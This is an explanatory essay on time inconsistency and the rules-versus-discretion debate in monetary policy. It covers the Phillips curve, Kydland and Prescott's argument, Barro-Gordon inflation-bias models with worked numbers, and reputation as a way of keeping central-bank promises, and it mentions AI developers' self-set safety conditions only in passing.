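# Time inconsistency and the rules-versus-discretion debate in monetary policy, and what it implies for AI developers

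## Central banks, expected inflation and the case for rules before 1977

Time inconsistency arises when the plan that is best to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later, after other people have acted on the announcement. Economists developed the idea mainly for central banks, the public institutions that manage a country's money. It transformed a debate that had run since the 1930s over whether a central bank should follow a rule or use its own judgement case by case. *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Fischer, 1988) adds the condition that no new information has appeared in the meantime. A plan is therefore not time-inconsistent merely because a government drops it when an unforeseen war breaks out.

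### What a central bank controls

A central bank such as the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) holds the accounts through which commercial banks pay one another, and it can create the money in those accounts. That lets it steer a short-term interest rate, roughly what banks charge each other for overnight loans. When it raises the rate, mortgages and business loans cost more, households and firms borrow and spend less, and firms with fewer customers hire fewer people and raise their prices more slowly. Cutting the rate has the opposite effect. The bank controls only the first step, and the rest depends on lenders, firms and households and can take a year or more.

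Older writing on monetary policy more often describes the same operation in terms of the quantity of money. The Fed buys government bonds with newly created money, which adds to the money stock and pushes short-term rates down. Selling bonds does the opposite. Dwyer's *Rules and Discretion in Monetary Policy* treats these purchases and sales as the Fed's main instrument, meaning the thing it moves directly, whereas it can only try to influence inflation or unemployment.

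### Expected inflation and the Phillips curve

Wages and many prices change only occasionally. A union that settles pay for the coming year, or a manufacturer that prints a price list, has to guess how other prices will change and set its own figure accordingly. If both sides of a pay negotiation expect prices to rise by 5 percent, a 5 percent raise only preserves the workers' purchasing power, and the employer who grants it plans to charge about 5 percent more. Expected inflation, the rate that households and firms build into wages, prices and contracts before the central bank sets policy, therefore produces actual inflation even when demand has not changed.

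In the early 1960s this point received little attention. A. W. Phillips had reported in 1958 that, over about a century, wages in Britain rose faster when unemployment was low. Mankiw and Reis (2018), in *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought*, recall how Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow presented the resulting "Phillips curve" in 1960 as a menu from which policymakers could pick a combination of unemployment and inflation. Samuelson and Solow warned that the menu might shift over time, but most readers forgot the warning. If the curve were stable, a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation.

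Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman, working separately, argued in 1967 and 1968 that it would not hold still. Phelps put the point in an equation, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sets out in *Edmund Phelps's Contributions to Macroeconomics* (2006), its account of the work for which he won the Nobel prize in economics:

π = πᵉ + f(u)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, u is the unemployment rate, and f is a function that falls as unemployment rises. At the unemployment rate u\*, f equals zero and inflation equals expected inflation. Phelps called this rate the equilibrium rate of unemployment, and Friedman called it the natural rate. Unemployment can stay below u\* only while inflation is higher than people expect, and people eventually adjust their expectations.

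In a hypothetical economy, equilibrium unemployment is 5 percent and everyone expects inflation of 2 percent. Each point of unemployment below 5 raises inflation one point above what people expect, and each point above 5 lowers it one point below. The central bank stimulates spending and holds unemployment at 4 percent, so inflation rises to 3 percent. If people then expect each year's inflation to match the last, keeping unemployment at 4 percent brings inflation of 4 percent the next year and 5 percent the year after. To return inflation to 2 percent, the central bank must then hold unemployment at 6 percent for three years, as long as it held it at 4.

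Friedman and Phelps explained the temporary gain differently. In Friedman's version, employers notice the general rise in prices before workers do and offer higher money wages. Workers mistake these for higher real wages and take more jobs, so employment grows until they realize that prices have risen too. He guessed that the effects wear off over two to five years. Phelps described firms that set pay based on what they expect other firms to pay, because a firm that pays less loses staff. At the equilibrium rate of unemployment, the average firm raises its wages at exactly the rate it expects others to. Both accounts imply a trade-off between unemployment and surprise inflation, but no long-run trade-off between unemployment and inflation itself.

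How new this argument was is disputed. According to *The historical place of the 'Friedman-Phelps' expectations critique*, economists had been making it for years and found it commonplace by the late 1960s, and the Academy concedes that Abba Lerner had something like it in 1949. Its acceptance owed more to events than to its originality. According to Humphrey (1986), the relation Phillips had found began to break down almost as soon as policymakers tried to exploit it. Mankiw and Reis report that most macroeconomists still accept the natural rate. A minority hold that a long slump can raise unemployment permanently, and Phelps himself allowed that a lasting trade-off might survive at very low inflation, where firms would have to cut money wages and workers strongly resist such cuts.

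### Rule, discretion and commitment

Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, explain the terms of the debate with an example from flood policy. A government does not want people to build houses on a floodplain, so it announces that it will not help flood victims. People build there anyway. When the river floods and the houses appear on television, the government pays for the damage, and people build there again.

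This government has discretion, meaning it chooses the best action afresh at each date, taking past actions and present expectations as given. Once the river floods, the houses are already built and the families are homeless, so paying is the humane thing to do. Under a rule, the policymaker decides and states in advance what it will do in each set of observable conditions. The rule could be never to pay flood relief, or to pay 10 percent of a house's pre-flood value. The second rule responds to events, but anyone thinking of building can work out the response beforehand.

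Commitment means fixing a later decision in advance or making it hard to change, and a commitment device is whatever does this. The government's announcement was not a commitment, because the government could easily go back on it. Buol and Vaughan suggest a constitutional amendment against flood relief as a commitment device, and a contract or an independent official in charge of the money might also work. Credibility is the degree to which others expect the policymaker to keep the promise, and in this case it determines whether anyone builds. A rule is not in itself a commitment, since a government can publish an exact formula and drop it a year later.

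Fischer describes rules and discretion in monetary policy as a continuum. At one end, the law tells the Fed to promote economic well-being and leaves it all its powers. At the other, the law orders it to increase its holdings of government bonds every week at an annual rate of 4 percent. Most proposals lie between those extremes. Dwyer points out that a central bank ordered to keep the price level constant would still need judgement to forecast how much money people will want to hold. A bank can also react to the state of the economy without using discretion, because a formula fixed in advance can prescribe the reaction. White makes this point in *The Theory of Monetary Institutions*, citing the economist Bennett McCallum.

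### Simons: rules against authorities

Until the First World War, the gold standard, under which a central bank had to exchange its notes for gold at a fixed price, served as something close to a rule. Fischer finds that central banks managed it actively and often broke its unwritten conventions, but they did have one clear objective that was mostly within their power to meet. The Fed opened during the war, when many of the warring countries had in effect left the gold standard, and it had no comparable instruction. Few people minded during the prosperous 1920s, before the Great Depression and its mass bank failures.

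Henry Simons, an economist at the University of Chicago, framed the debate in his 1936 article "Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy", collected in *Economic Policy for a Free Society* (1948). He wrote that a democracy with free enterprise needs a stable framework of definite rules that legislators change only gradually. Businesses can plan around a known rule, but under an "authority" with a vague mandate they have to guess what officials will do next. In 1935 Simons had complained that investment was becoming "largely a speculation in the future actions of the Federal Reserve Board". He also thought it wrong in principle to leave something this important to the will of a few officials.

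For the time being, he wanted a rule that kept a price index constant, carried out mainly by the Treasury through taxing, spending and borrowing. A fixed quantity of money attracted him more as a distant ideal, but it would have required an overhaul of banking and left prices exposed to changes in velocity, the rate at which money passes from hand to hand. He thought almost any of several rules would do about as well once people had accepted it and planned around it. He cared more that the rule be simple enough for the public to notice when politicians tampered with it.

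Tavlas (2020), in *A Reconsideration of the Doctrinal Foundations of Monetary-Policy Rules*, distinguishes Simons's position from that of Irving Fisher. Both wanted a stable price level, but Fisher wanted to give officials enough power to achieve it, while Simons wanted to constrain them. Simons added that if everyone could see that the agency had the means to enforce the rule, the rule would partly enforce itself, because businesses and speculators would act on the assumption that it would hold.

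### Friedman: constant money growth

Friedman took the argument to Washington. In 1958, according to Dellas and Tavlas, in *Friedman and the Bernanke-Taylor Debate on Rules versus Constrained Discretion*, he proposed to Congress's Joint Economic Committee that the money supply should grow at a constant rate, and in 1960 he gave the proposal a full statement. White sets out the arithmetic behind the rate. Over any period, and to a close approximation,

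growth of money + growth of velocity = inflation + growth of real output.

In 1960, Friedman estimated that the velocity of money had been falling by about 1 percent a year and output growing by about 3 percent, so zero inflation required the money supply to grow by about 4 percent a year. He would have accepted any steady rate between 3 and 5 percent, because he cared more about the constraint than the exact number.

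Friedman's case for the rule began with the limits of what central banks know. The Fed's actions affect the economy after long and unpredictable lags, so money created to fight a recession may take effect only once the recovery is under way, and feed a boom. Friedman and Anna Schwartz had studied the Fed's record and concluded that it had often destabilised the economy, most severely in the Depression.

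Friedman also distrusted the Fed's motives. He argued that it had bent to public opinion and political pressure, and that its goals were too vague for anyone to hold it to account. A fixed growth rate for the money supply, he thought, would help it resist that pressure and give the public a standard to judge it by. By the 1980s the Fed had been claiming for 25 years that it could not hit such targets, so he wanted to remove the excuse by freezing the monetary base, the currency and bank reserves that the Fed controls directly. Forder, in *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address*, reads even the 1967 lecture on unemployment as chiefly a plea for rules, whereas the usual view is that its target was the Phillips curve.

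Fischer accepts some of this and rejects a good deal. He thinks it worthwhile to shield the central bank from politics, though he sees a tension with the preference for democratic decisions. He doubts the value of the yardstick, since hitting a money target proves little if the target has little to do with prices and jobs. He also sees little value in certainty about the money stock, because people want certainty about prices and output and have no reason to care how much money is in circulation. He argues that long lags alone are no obstacle to intervention, since a bank that knows them can allow for them. Unpredictable lags do make each intervention a gamble, but the sensible response is usually to intervene less rather than never.

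Money growth of 4 percent a year would also have failed to keep prices stable. White reports McCallum's calculation that velocity rose by 2.5 percent a year between 1954 and 1986 instead of falling by 1 percent a year, so the rule would have produced inflation of about 3.5 percent. White adds that velocity rose partly because the Fed let money grow much faster than Friedman advised, so the rule would have missed by less than this calculation suggests. Even so, Mankiw and Reis write that the instability of velocity persuaded most economists that a money target would make prices and incomes swing widely.

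### Why discretion still seemed at least as good

Apart from Simons's point of principle, these arguments depend on policymakers who know too little, which is why lags matter, or who want the wrong things, which is why political pressure matters. If constant money growth were the best policy, a central banker who understood the economy as well as anyone can and wanted only what is good for the public could follow it without a rule, and could still change course if something better came along. Fischer says that until 1977 this was the weak spot in the whole case for rules. Discretion appeared to dominate because a policymaker could always adopt a good rule by choice. Dwyer recalls the same reasoning as common at the time and quotes the economist Stephen Turnovsky, who wrote in 1977 that a well-chosen discretionary policy would "always be superior" to holding the instrument constant.

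Friedman did see the difficulty. In 1962 he compared a monetary rule with the Bill of Rights. People who judged each unpopular speaker separately would silence many of them, he argued, yet the same people would vote for free speech as a principle. Ten years later he claimed that the same policy would steady the public's expectations better if the central bank followed it by rule rather than by discretion. Fischer comments that the basis for this claim was not clear. The models of the time were part of the trouble. Phelps's 1967 analysis assumes that people form their expectations from past inflation, so a binding promise about next year would not change what they expect.

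The floodplain example fits badly with the argument for keeping options open, even though that argument looks airtight. The government is competent and kind and keeps every option open, yet it ends up with ruined houses and a bill. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used the same example in 1977 to argue that a central bank is in a similar position. They were asking what anyone gains by tying the hands of policymakers who are able and mean well. People now ask the same question about AI developers, who publish safety conditions for their own systems and remain free to rewrite them.

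## Why a well-meaning policymaker produces too much inflation

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a policymaker who takes the best available action at every date can end up with a worse result than one who follows a rule, even under assumptions favorable to discretion. Their policymaker knows the size and timing of each action's effects and wants exactly what society agrees is a good outcome. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on Friedman's worry that policymakers don't know the lags.

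Many economists at the time wanted to steer the economy with optimal control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to guide a rocket. An engineer can recompute the best course at every moment because the rocket's current motion doesn't depend on the engineer's future decisions. But households and firms act now on what they expect the government to do next.

### The two-period argument

Suppose a government chooses one policy now, g₁, and another later, g₂. The public makes one decision now, d₁, and another later, d₂. Because people look ahead, d₁ depends on both today's policy and the policy they expect later. Social welfare, S, depends on all four choices.

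A government with discretion chooses g₂ when the second period arrives, and by then people have already made decision d₁. It adjusts g₂ until a small change would do no further good, counting the direct effect on welfare and the effect that works through d₂:

∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂d₂)(∂d₂/∂g₂) = 0

Each fraction measures how much the item on top changes when the item below rises slightly. A government that fixes g₂ at the outset, and can hold itself to it, has one more effect to count:

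∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂d₂)(∂d₂/∂g₂) + (∂d₁/∂g₂)[∂S/∂d₁ + (∂S/∂d₂)(∂d₂/∂d₁)] = 0

The extra term is the response of people's early decisions to the later policy, multiplied by what those early decisions are worth to society. If either factor is zero, the two governments choose the same g₂. Otherwise they choose differently, and the government with discretion does worse over the two periods together. It is still right to ignore the extra term in the second period, because nothing it does then can change d₁.

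Kydland and Prescott call the policy that solves the shorter equation "consistent" because the government will want to carry it out when the time comes. This consistent policy is the same as discretion, and the better plan is time-inconsistent.

Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs every future consequence of a decision, but ignores how expectations of that decision affected earlier behavior, because people have already acted on their forecast of today's policy. The argument therefore does not depend on a short time horizon, although *Time Consistency*, on the economics blog Money and Banking, describes a central banker "with a short horizon" who stimulates the economy after promising stable prices. A longer horizon helps only if today's conduct changes what people expect next time, which is how a reputation works.

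### Levees and patents

In Kydland and Prescott's version of the floodplain story, the government protects the houses with dams and levees instead of compensating the owners. To illustrate their argument, suppose a group of families would gain $10 million in total from living by the river instead of on a nearby hill. Floods would cost them $50 million without protection, and levees would cost taxpayers $30 million.

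If nobody builds by the river, society gains and loses nothing. If the families build, society loses $20 million on balance if the government adds levees and $40 million if it doesn't. Once the houses stand, a humane government chooses the smaller loss and orders the levees. The families can work this out beforehand. They expect to gain $10 million while taxpayers pay $30 million for the levees, so they build.

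If the government could not build levees, the families would compare a gain of 10 with a loss of 50 and stay on the hill. The government would never have to leave anyone to drown, because expecting no levees would be enough to keep the families away. Kydland and Prescott also mention a more direct solution, a law against building on the flood plain, which controls the families' decision instead of the government's later one.

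Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, society does best to let every manufacturer copy it. *Rules versus Discretion* (Barro, 1984) explains that a policymaker with no past commitments would cancel all existing patents, supposedly once and for all, and go on issuing new ones. Prospective inventors would then expect their own patents to be cancelled too. Nobody recommends this. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of a temporary monopoly, and expect the law to hold. Kydland and Prescott objected that the same economists recommended discretion for inflation and unemployment, which Kydland and Prescott thought was just as absurd.

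### Strotz's consumer and the changing ranking of dates

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had already studied why a person abandons his own plan for spreading consumption over time. Even if he correctly foresees his future desires and resources, he will generally break the plan if the weight he gives to a pleasure depends on how far away it is. Suppose he gives a weight of 1 to this year's pleasures, 0.6 to next year's and 0.5 to those of the year after. Planning today, he values the two later years almost equally and divides his savings between them accordingly. When next year comes, its pleasures have a weight of 1 and the following year's only 0.6, so he spends more than he planned.

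A person will keep to his plan if he discounts at a constant rate, with weights of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on for successive years, because each year then always counts for 0.8 of the year before it. Someone who discounts in any other way can "precommit", in Strotz's word, by closing off later options or arranging a penalty for his future self. He can also choose a plan that takes his later disobedience into account. Strotz opened his article with a line from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to bind him.

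*Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* (Chari 1988) distinguishes Kydland and Prescott's problem from Strotz's. Strotz's consumer has tastes that change over time, in the sense that his relative valuation of two dates shifts as they come closer, even though he always discounts in the same way. Kydland and Prescott's government keeps the same tastes, and its problem arises because there is more than one decision-maker. The consumer would still overspend if he lived alone on an island, whereas the government would carry out its original plan if it had no one else's choices to influence.

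Odysseus fits Strotz's consumer better than he fits a central bank, though writing on central banks, including Money and Banking, often uses him too. He expects the sirens' song to change what he wants, while a benevolent central bank wants the same thing before and after people have set their wages.

### Inflation under discretion, worked through

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation and unemployment. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, turned it into a model with squared costs, and a version with output in place of unemployment takes only two equations. The first describes the economy:

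x = π − πᵉ + u

As before, π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation. The output gap, x, is the percentage difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. In Phelps's equation u stood for unemployment, but here it stands for shocks to output, such as a jump in the price of oil, and is zero. The equation is the Friedman-Phelps relation restated for output.

The second equation measures how bad the outcome is, for the public as much as for the central bank:

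Loss = ½[π² + L(x − k)²]

The loss rises with inflation and with the distance between the output gap and a desired level, k. Squaring makes large misses count disproportionately. L is the weight on output relative to inflation. The examples below set L to 0.5 and k to 4, so the bank would like output to be 4 percent above the level the economy can sustain. The loss has no natural unit, so only comparisons between losses are meaningful.

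People set wages and prices first, according to the inflation they expect, and the bank then chooses inflation. Under discretion it takes πᵉ as given. A little more inflation raises the cost of inflation in proportion to π and lowers the cost of insufficient output in proportion to L(k − x). The bank stops where the two are equal, π = L(k − x). Substituting π − πᵉ for x gives its best choice for any expectation:

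π = L(k + πᵉ)/(1 + L) = (4 + πᵉ)/3

People understand the bank's position and can work out this formula themselves. Their expectation is correct only if π = πᵉ, which happens at π = Lk, or 2 percent. Since nobody is surprised, the output gap is zero, and the loss is ½[4 + 0.5 × 16] = 6.

If the bank can bind itself to zero inflation before people set their wages, they expect zero inflation, and both inflation and the output gap are zero. The loss is ½[0 + 0.5 × 16] = 4. Output is the same as under discretion, where inflation is 2 percent. This extra average inflation, which brings no lasting gain in output or jobs, is the inflation bias.

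| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank breaks a promise that people believed | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| The bank keeps a promise of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| The bank delivers zero when people expect 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 9 |

The last case shows why the bank can't solve the problem just by resolving to keep inflation at zero. If people have already built 2 percent inflation into their wages, zero inflation causes a recession and the loss rises to 9. Given those expectations, 2 percent is the bank's best choice.

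A policymaker who cares more about output produces more inflation. If L were 1 instead of 0.5, inflation under discretion would be 4 percent, and output would be no higher.

### Why the surprise cannot last

The loss in the table is lowest, at 2.67, when the bank promises zero inflation, people believe it, and the bank then breaks its promise. With expected inflation at zero, the bank's formula gives inflation of 4/3, or 1.33 percent. Output rises 1.33 percent above its sustainable level, and the loss is ½[1.78 + 0.5 × 7.11] = 2.67. Both the bank and the public are better off than if the bank had kept its promise.

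But people who understand the formula will not expect zero inflation. If they expect 1.33 percent, the bank's best choice is 1.78. If they expect 1.78, it is 1.93. Each step closes two-thirds of the remaining distance to 2 percent, where the process stops. At that point another tenth of a point of inflation would do about as much harm as the extra output would do good, so the bank has no reason to surprise anyone. Barro remarks that people often call the low-inflation outcome time inconsistent when, without something to enforce it, it is not an equilibrium.

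The result holds even if people simply expect last year's inflation to continue. If the bank does what is best for each year in isolation, inflation follows the same path of 1.33, 1.78 and 1.93 percent, while the boom shrinks from 1.33 percent of output to 0.44 and then 0.15. After two years the total loss is 7.4, compared with 8 for a bank that kept its promise, but after three years it is 13, compared with 12. A far-sighted bank would inflate less, because it would take into account the effect of this year's inflation on next year's expectations. Kydland and Prescott accept that control theory would work if expectations followed past prices mechanically.

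Kydland and Prescott thought that assumption implausible, because when voters replace a government with one that cares more about unemployment, people revise their forecasts at once, before any price has changed. They assumed rational expectations instead, meaning that people's forecasts are right on average. They admitted that the evidence was still in dispute. One study had found a pattern in firms' forecast errors, and they replied that the measurements might be biased and that firms would stop making the error now that economists had published it. The second reply is not very convincing, but their argument doesn't require full rationality, only that people can partly predict how policy will respond to events.

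Kydland and Prescott also considered a policymaker who has to learn how the economy works. They simulated a government that varies a tax credit for business investment to steady an industry. Economists estimate how firms respond, the government computes the best policy from that estimate, and firms adapt to the new policy, which makes the estimate wrong. Then the cycle repeats. The process usually settled on the discretionary policy, and in each such case they found a fixed formula that performed better, typically by a wide margin. In one example the government improved matters for two rounds and then made them worse than if it had left the credit alone. In another the fluctuations grew with every round. They chose some of the numbers for illustration, and they described their models as far from a tested theory of economic fluctuations.

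They advised adopting simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They suggested that Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. The delay would let many people adjust their wages and contracts before a change took effect, leaving little room for surprise.

### Where k comes from

All of this depends on k being above zero, which means the central bank wants more output than the economy can sustain. Barro and Gordon argue that a benevolent bank would want this because the sustainable level is itself too low, partly because of income taxes. Suppose an hour of someone's work is worth $100 to an employer, she would keep $65 after tax, and she values her free time at $80. She stays at home, although working would have left society $20 better off. Unemployment benefits can also reduce the amount of work people choose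 to do. A surprise inflation that draws people like her into work does some good, and the bank is right to value it.

Monopoly has a similar effect. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) uses a model in which each household is the only seller of its own product and wants to charge more than the average price. Everyone charges too much and sells too little. Households fix their wages in advance, so surprise inflation erodes the markup. Inflation under discretion is proportional to the desired markup.

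Politics can make k positive without any of this, if ministers want a boom before an election and the bank obeys them. Stokey observes that a government whose aims differ from the public's may have the same incentive to mislead, but that would be unsurprising.

If k is zero, the bank wants only the output the economy can sustain. Its best choice of inflation is then one-third of what people expect, so their expectations are correct only at zero. Discretion and a kept promise both give a loss of zero. The bias grows in proportion to k, and the extra loss from discretion grows with the square of k. Halving k to 2 cuts inflation under discretion from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the extra loss from 2 to 0.5. Economists dispute whether actual central bankers aim for more output than the economy can sustain.

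Removing the taxes and monopolies would be best, but a government has to raise money somehow, and Barro and Gordon doubt that it can do so without discouraging some work. Barro ranks removing the distortion first, low inflation under an enforced rule second, and discretion third. A central bank that tries to achieve the first-best outcome through surprise inflation ends up with the third-best.

### A simpler version, and the temptation of debt

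Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, use a plainer cost:

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here a measures the harm from inflation and b the benefit of each point of surprise inflation. The model is nearly the same as the earlier one. With L at 0.5 and k at 4, and without shocks, the earlier loss multiplies out to ½π² − 2x + ¼x² + 4. Without the ¼x² and the constant 4, this is Barro and Gordon's cost function with a equal to 1 and b equal to 2. Inflation under discretion is b/a, again 2 percent.

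In the linear model, the loss is 2 under discretion, 0 if the bank keeps its promise, and −2 if it breaks a promise that people believed. The corresponding losses in the earlier model, measured relative to keeping the promise, are 2, 0 and −1.33. Breaking a promise is more attractive in the linear model because each point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit, however large the boom already is. For the same reason, the bank chooses 2 percent inflation whatever people expect. The linear model makes the arithmetic easier but exaggerates the temptation to break a promise.

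In the linear version, making inflation less harmful raises its total cost under discretion. Suppose some reform, such as indexing wages and tax brackets to prices, halves the harm from any given rate of inflation, so that a falls from 1 to 0.5, and leaves b unchanged. Inflation under discretion doubles to 4 percent, and its total cost doubles from 2 to 4. Barro concludes that if people come to think of inflation as no great problem, they will get a lot of it.

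The benefit b can come from government revenue instead of jobs. Calvo (1978), in *On the Time Consistency of Optimal Policy in a Monetary Economy*, assumed that every available tax distorts people's choices and that people foresee the future perfectly. He found that the best monetary policy must then be time inconsistent. Kydland and Prescott (1980), in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations*, read his result as tax theory, since inflation works as a tax on holding money. People decide how much cash to hold based on the inflation they expect. Once they hold it, the government can take part of its value through unexpected inflation without discouraging them from holding it, because they have already made that decision.

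Chari describes the same temptation in taxing capital. The best plan is to tax machinery lightly in future years to encourage investment, but once the machinery is built, the government does best to tax it heavily. The Minneapolis Fed notes that in Calvo's case the present government and its successor both aim to maximise social welfare, yet their interests conflict.

Government debt increases the temptation to inflate. Barro and Gordon put the US public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so a surprise inflation of 1 percent would have cut its real value by about $10 billion. The Federal Reserve's revenue from creating money that year was about $8 billion. Persson, Persson and Svensson (1987), in *Time Consistency of Fiscal and Monetary Policy*, showed that the government could remove the incentive by issuing a particular mix of ordinary and inflation-indexed bonds. That addresses the gain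 from eroding money and debt, but the central bank could still want to inflate to create a boom.

### What the result assumes, and how much it explains

According to Stokey, the problem arises only if people's current decisions depend on the policy they expect and affect others in ways they ignore. Both conditions hold on the floodplain, where families plan around future levees and leave taxpayers to pay for them. If either condition is missing, a benevolent government has no reason to announce one policy and carry out another.

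If everyone believed the promise of zero inflation and the bank broke it, everyone would be better off, with a loss of 2.67 instead of 4. People still don't believe the promise because, although they have identical preferences, they don't act as a group. A worker who accepts a wage based on zero inflation while others correctly expect more ends up underpaid, and her belief alone is too small to affect national output. So each worker protects herself by expecting the higher inflation.

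This argument doesn't show that time inconsistency is the usual cause of bad policy. The NBER's *Edward C. Prescott and Finn E. Kydland Shared 2004 Nobel Prize* reports that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences honoured Kydland and Prescott partly for explaining how economies get stuck with high inflation even when their governments say they want stable prices. But Stokey thinks many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or pressure from special interests. She suggests the inflation of the 1970s, which hit several countries while economists were developing this theory, may have been one of them.

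## When reputation is enough to keep a promise

The central bank in the worked example sets policy once, so breaking its promise has no later consequences for it. Real central banks set policy year after year, and people remember what happened last time. If a broken promise makes people expect high inflation the following year, the bank has a reason to deliver zero inflation even though no law or contract obliges it to.

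### What a broken promise costs

In the squared-cost model, the bank's loss is 4 if it keeps a promise of zero inflation, 2.67 if it breaks a promise that people believed, and 6 under discretion. Breaking the promise therefore gives the bank a one-time gain of 1.33.

Suppose people believe the bank's announcement as long as last year's inflation matched their expectations. If it didn't, they expect the discretionary rate of 2 percent for one year. The bank's best choice in that year is to deliver 2 percent, so their expectation is correct, and the year after that they believe the announcement again. Surprising people therefore causes the bank to lose 6 instead of 4 in the following year.

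Whether this deters the bank depends on the discount factor, q, which is the weight it gives to next year's losses compared with this year's. At q = 0.9, a loss of 10 next year counts the same as a loss of 9 now. If people distrust the bank for one year after it breaks its promise, it loses an extra 2 the next year, which counts as 2q now. It keeps its promise if 2q is at least 1.33, the gain from breaking it, so q must be at least 2/3. If people distrust it for two years, q must be at least 0.46. If they never trust it again, it loses an extra 2 in every later year, equivalent to a loss of 2q/(1 − q) now, and q must be at least 0.4.

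These thresholds are easy to meet. Someone who discounts the future at 5 percent a year has a q of about 0.95. A period in the model is the time the bank can benefit from a surprise before people adjust, so if wage contracts run for three years, q is 0.95³, or 0.86, and the promise still holds. A short tenure weakens the promise more than ordinary impatience does. Barro and Gordon, who worked out this kind of argument in their 1983 paper, treat any chance that the relationship will end as a reduction in q. A governor who has a 30 percent chance of losing the job within the year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, has a q of 0.95 × 0.7, which is just below 2/3.

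### The lowest inflation that reputation can support

Barro and Gordon reached a less optimistic result because they used the linear cost function. With a (the harm from inflation) at 1 and b (the benefit of surprise) at 2, as before, breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the bank 2 this year and loses it 2 next year. Because the bank discounts next year's loss, one year of distrust is never enough to make it keep the promise. Barro and Gordon point out that the gain and loss are exactly equal only with this cost function. In the squared-cost model, the bank gains only 1.33 from its surprise, so a penalty of 2 can outweigh it.

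The bank can still keep a more modest promise. If it promises inflation of π\* and people believe it, its best way to cheat is to go to the discretionary rate, b/a. The gain and the cost are then:

gain this year = (a/2)(b/a − π\*)²

cost next year, as seen today = q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π\*²]

For a promise of 1 percent, the gain is 0.5 and the cost 1.5q, so any q above 1/3 is enough. Raising the promised rate from zero shrinks the gain faster than the cost. The lowest rate that the bank will stick to is the one that makes them equal:

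π\* = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

At q = 0.9 this gives 0.11 percent, and at q = 0.5 it gives 0.67 percent. A bank that cares nothing about the future ends up at 2 percent, the same as under discretion. Here too, the lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise falls if the public distrusts it for longer after a broken promise. If trust never returns, the bank can credibly promise zero inflation even in the linear model once q reaches 0.5.

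The best promise can be an inflation rate that varies with circumstances. Suppose b is 3 in emergencies, such as wars, and 1 in calm years, the two are equally likely, and people form their expectations before they know which kind of year it will be. A bank that always delivers zero inflation has an average cost of 0. If it allows 1 percent inflation in emergencies and zero otherwise, people expect 0.5 percent and the average cost is −0.25. If it allows 1 percent in emergencies and pushes inflation to −1 percent in calm years, people expect zero and the average cost is −0.5. The bank causes a small recession in calm years to keep expected inflation low, which makes inflation in an emergency a larger and more useful surprise. Barro and Gordon describe this as investing in credibility when doing so does less harm. One year of distrust can't enforce this ideal rule either. The enforceable version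 adds the floor from the formula to the inflation rate in every year.

### Who decides on the punishment?

Each household in these models is trying to forecast accurately, not to punish the bank. After a broken promise, it expects 2 percent inflation because everyone else does, and because the bank delivers 2 percent when households expect it.

This explains why distrust can sustain itself, but not why people settle on one pattern of distrust over another. In the linear model with q at 0.9, every inflation rate from 0.11 to 2 percent is an equilibrium, meaning nobody has a reason to depart from it alone. Distrust might last one year, five years, or forever, and Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to choose between these durations. They assumed that the bank announces the best inflation rate it can sustain and that people go along with it.

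Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, objects that a government has obvious reasons to make false announcements, so people are unlikely to coordinate on them. In his view, these models replace a cooperation problem with a coordination problem. He also finds it implausible that expected inflation jumps as far after a tiny breach as after a massive one. To show how little the theory rules out, he constructs a harsher punishment in which people expect inflation above the discretionary rate for a year. The bank meets that expectation because doing so is the only way to regain their trust. This threat would support even lower inflation than the formula allows, though Rogoff doesn't think it likely.

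Distrusting the bank after a broken promise hurts the public as well as the bank, so both would be better off if people believed the next announcement straight away. But if people always did, the bank could break its promises without being punished. Barro and Gordon note that a bank able to restore its reputation instantly is back under discretion.

Stokey is less troubled by the number of equilibria. Many of them look the same as long as the bank keeps its word, and differ only in what follows a breach, which is rare. This addresses how long distrust lasts, but not how a country with high inflation reaches an equilibrium with low inflation, since repeating the discretionary outcome forever is also an equilibrium. Stokey concedes that theory explains little about how policymakers build a reputation. She suggests that this may fall to the central banker personally, who has to persuade people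 that everyone else believes the bank too.

### The last period

Suppose a governor has a ten-year term and doesn't care what happens after it. In year 10 he has no reputation left to protect, so he breaks his promise and delivers 2 percent inflation, as people expect. Because people will expect 2 percent in year 10 whatever he does in year 9, he has no reason to keep his promise in year 9 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A promise that would hold with no fixed end therefore fails once everyone knows the end date. Barro and Gordon avoided this problem by assuming that nobody knows that date.

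Rogoff shows that the collapse depends on the governor being completely indifferent to what follows. If he cares even slightly, he can credibly promise a little less than 2 percent inflation in year 10. He then has something small to lose in year 9, which supports a lower rate that year, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. If the term is long enough, inflation can be very low in the early years.

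### Imitating a governor who keeps his word

Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Inflation and Reputation*, and Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, addressed the last-period problem differently, by dropping the assumption that people know what kind of policymaker they face. They borrowed this method from game theorists, who had developed it to study competition between firms.

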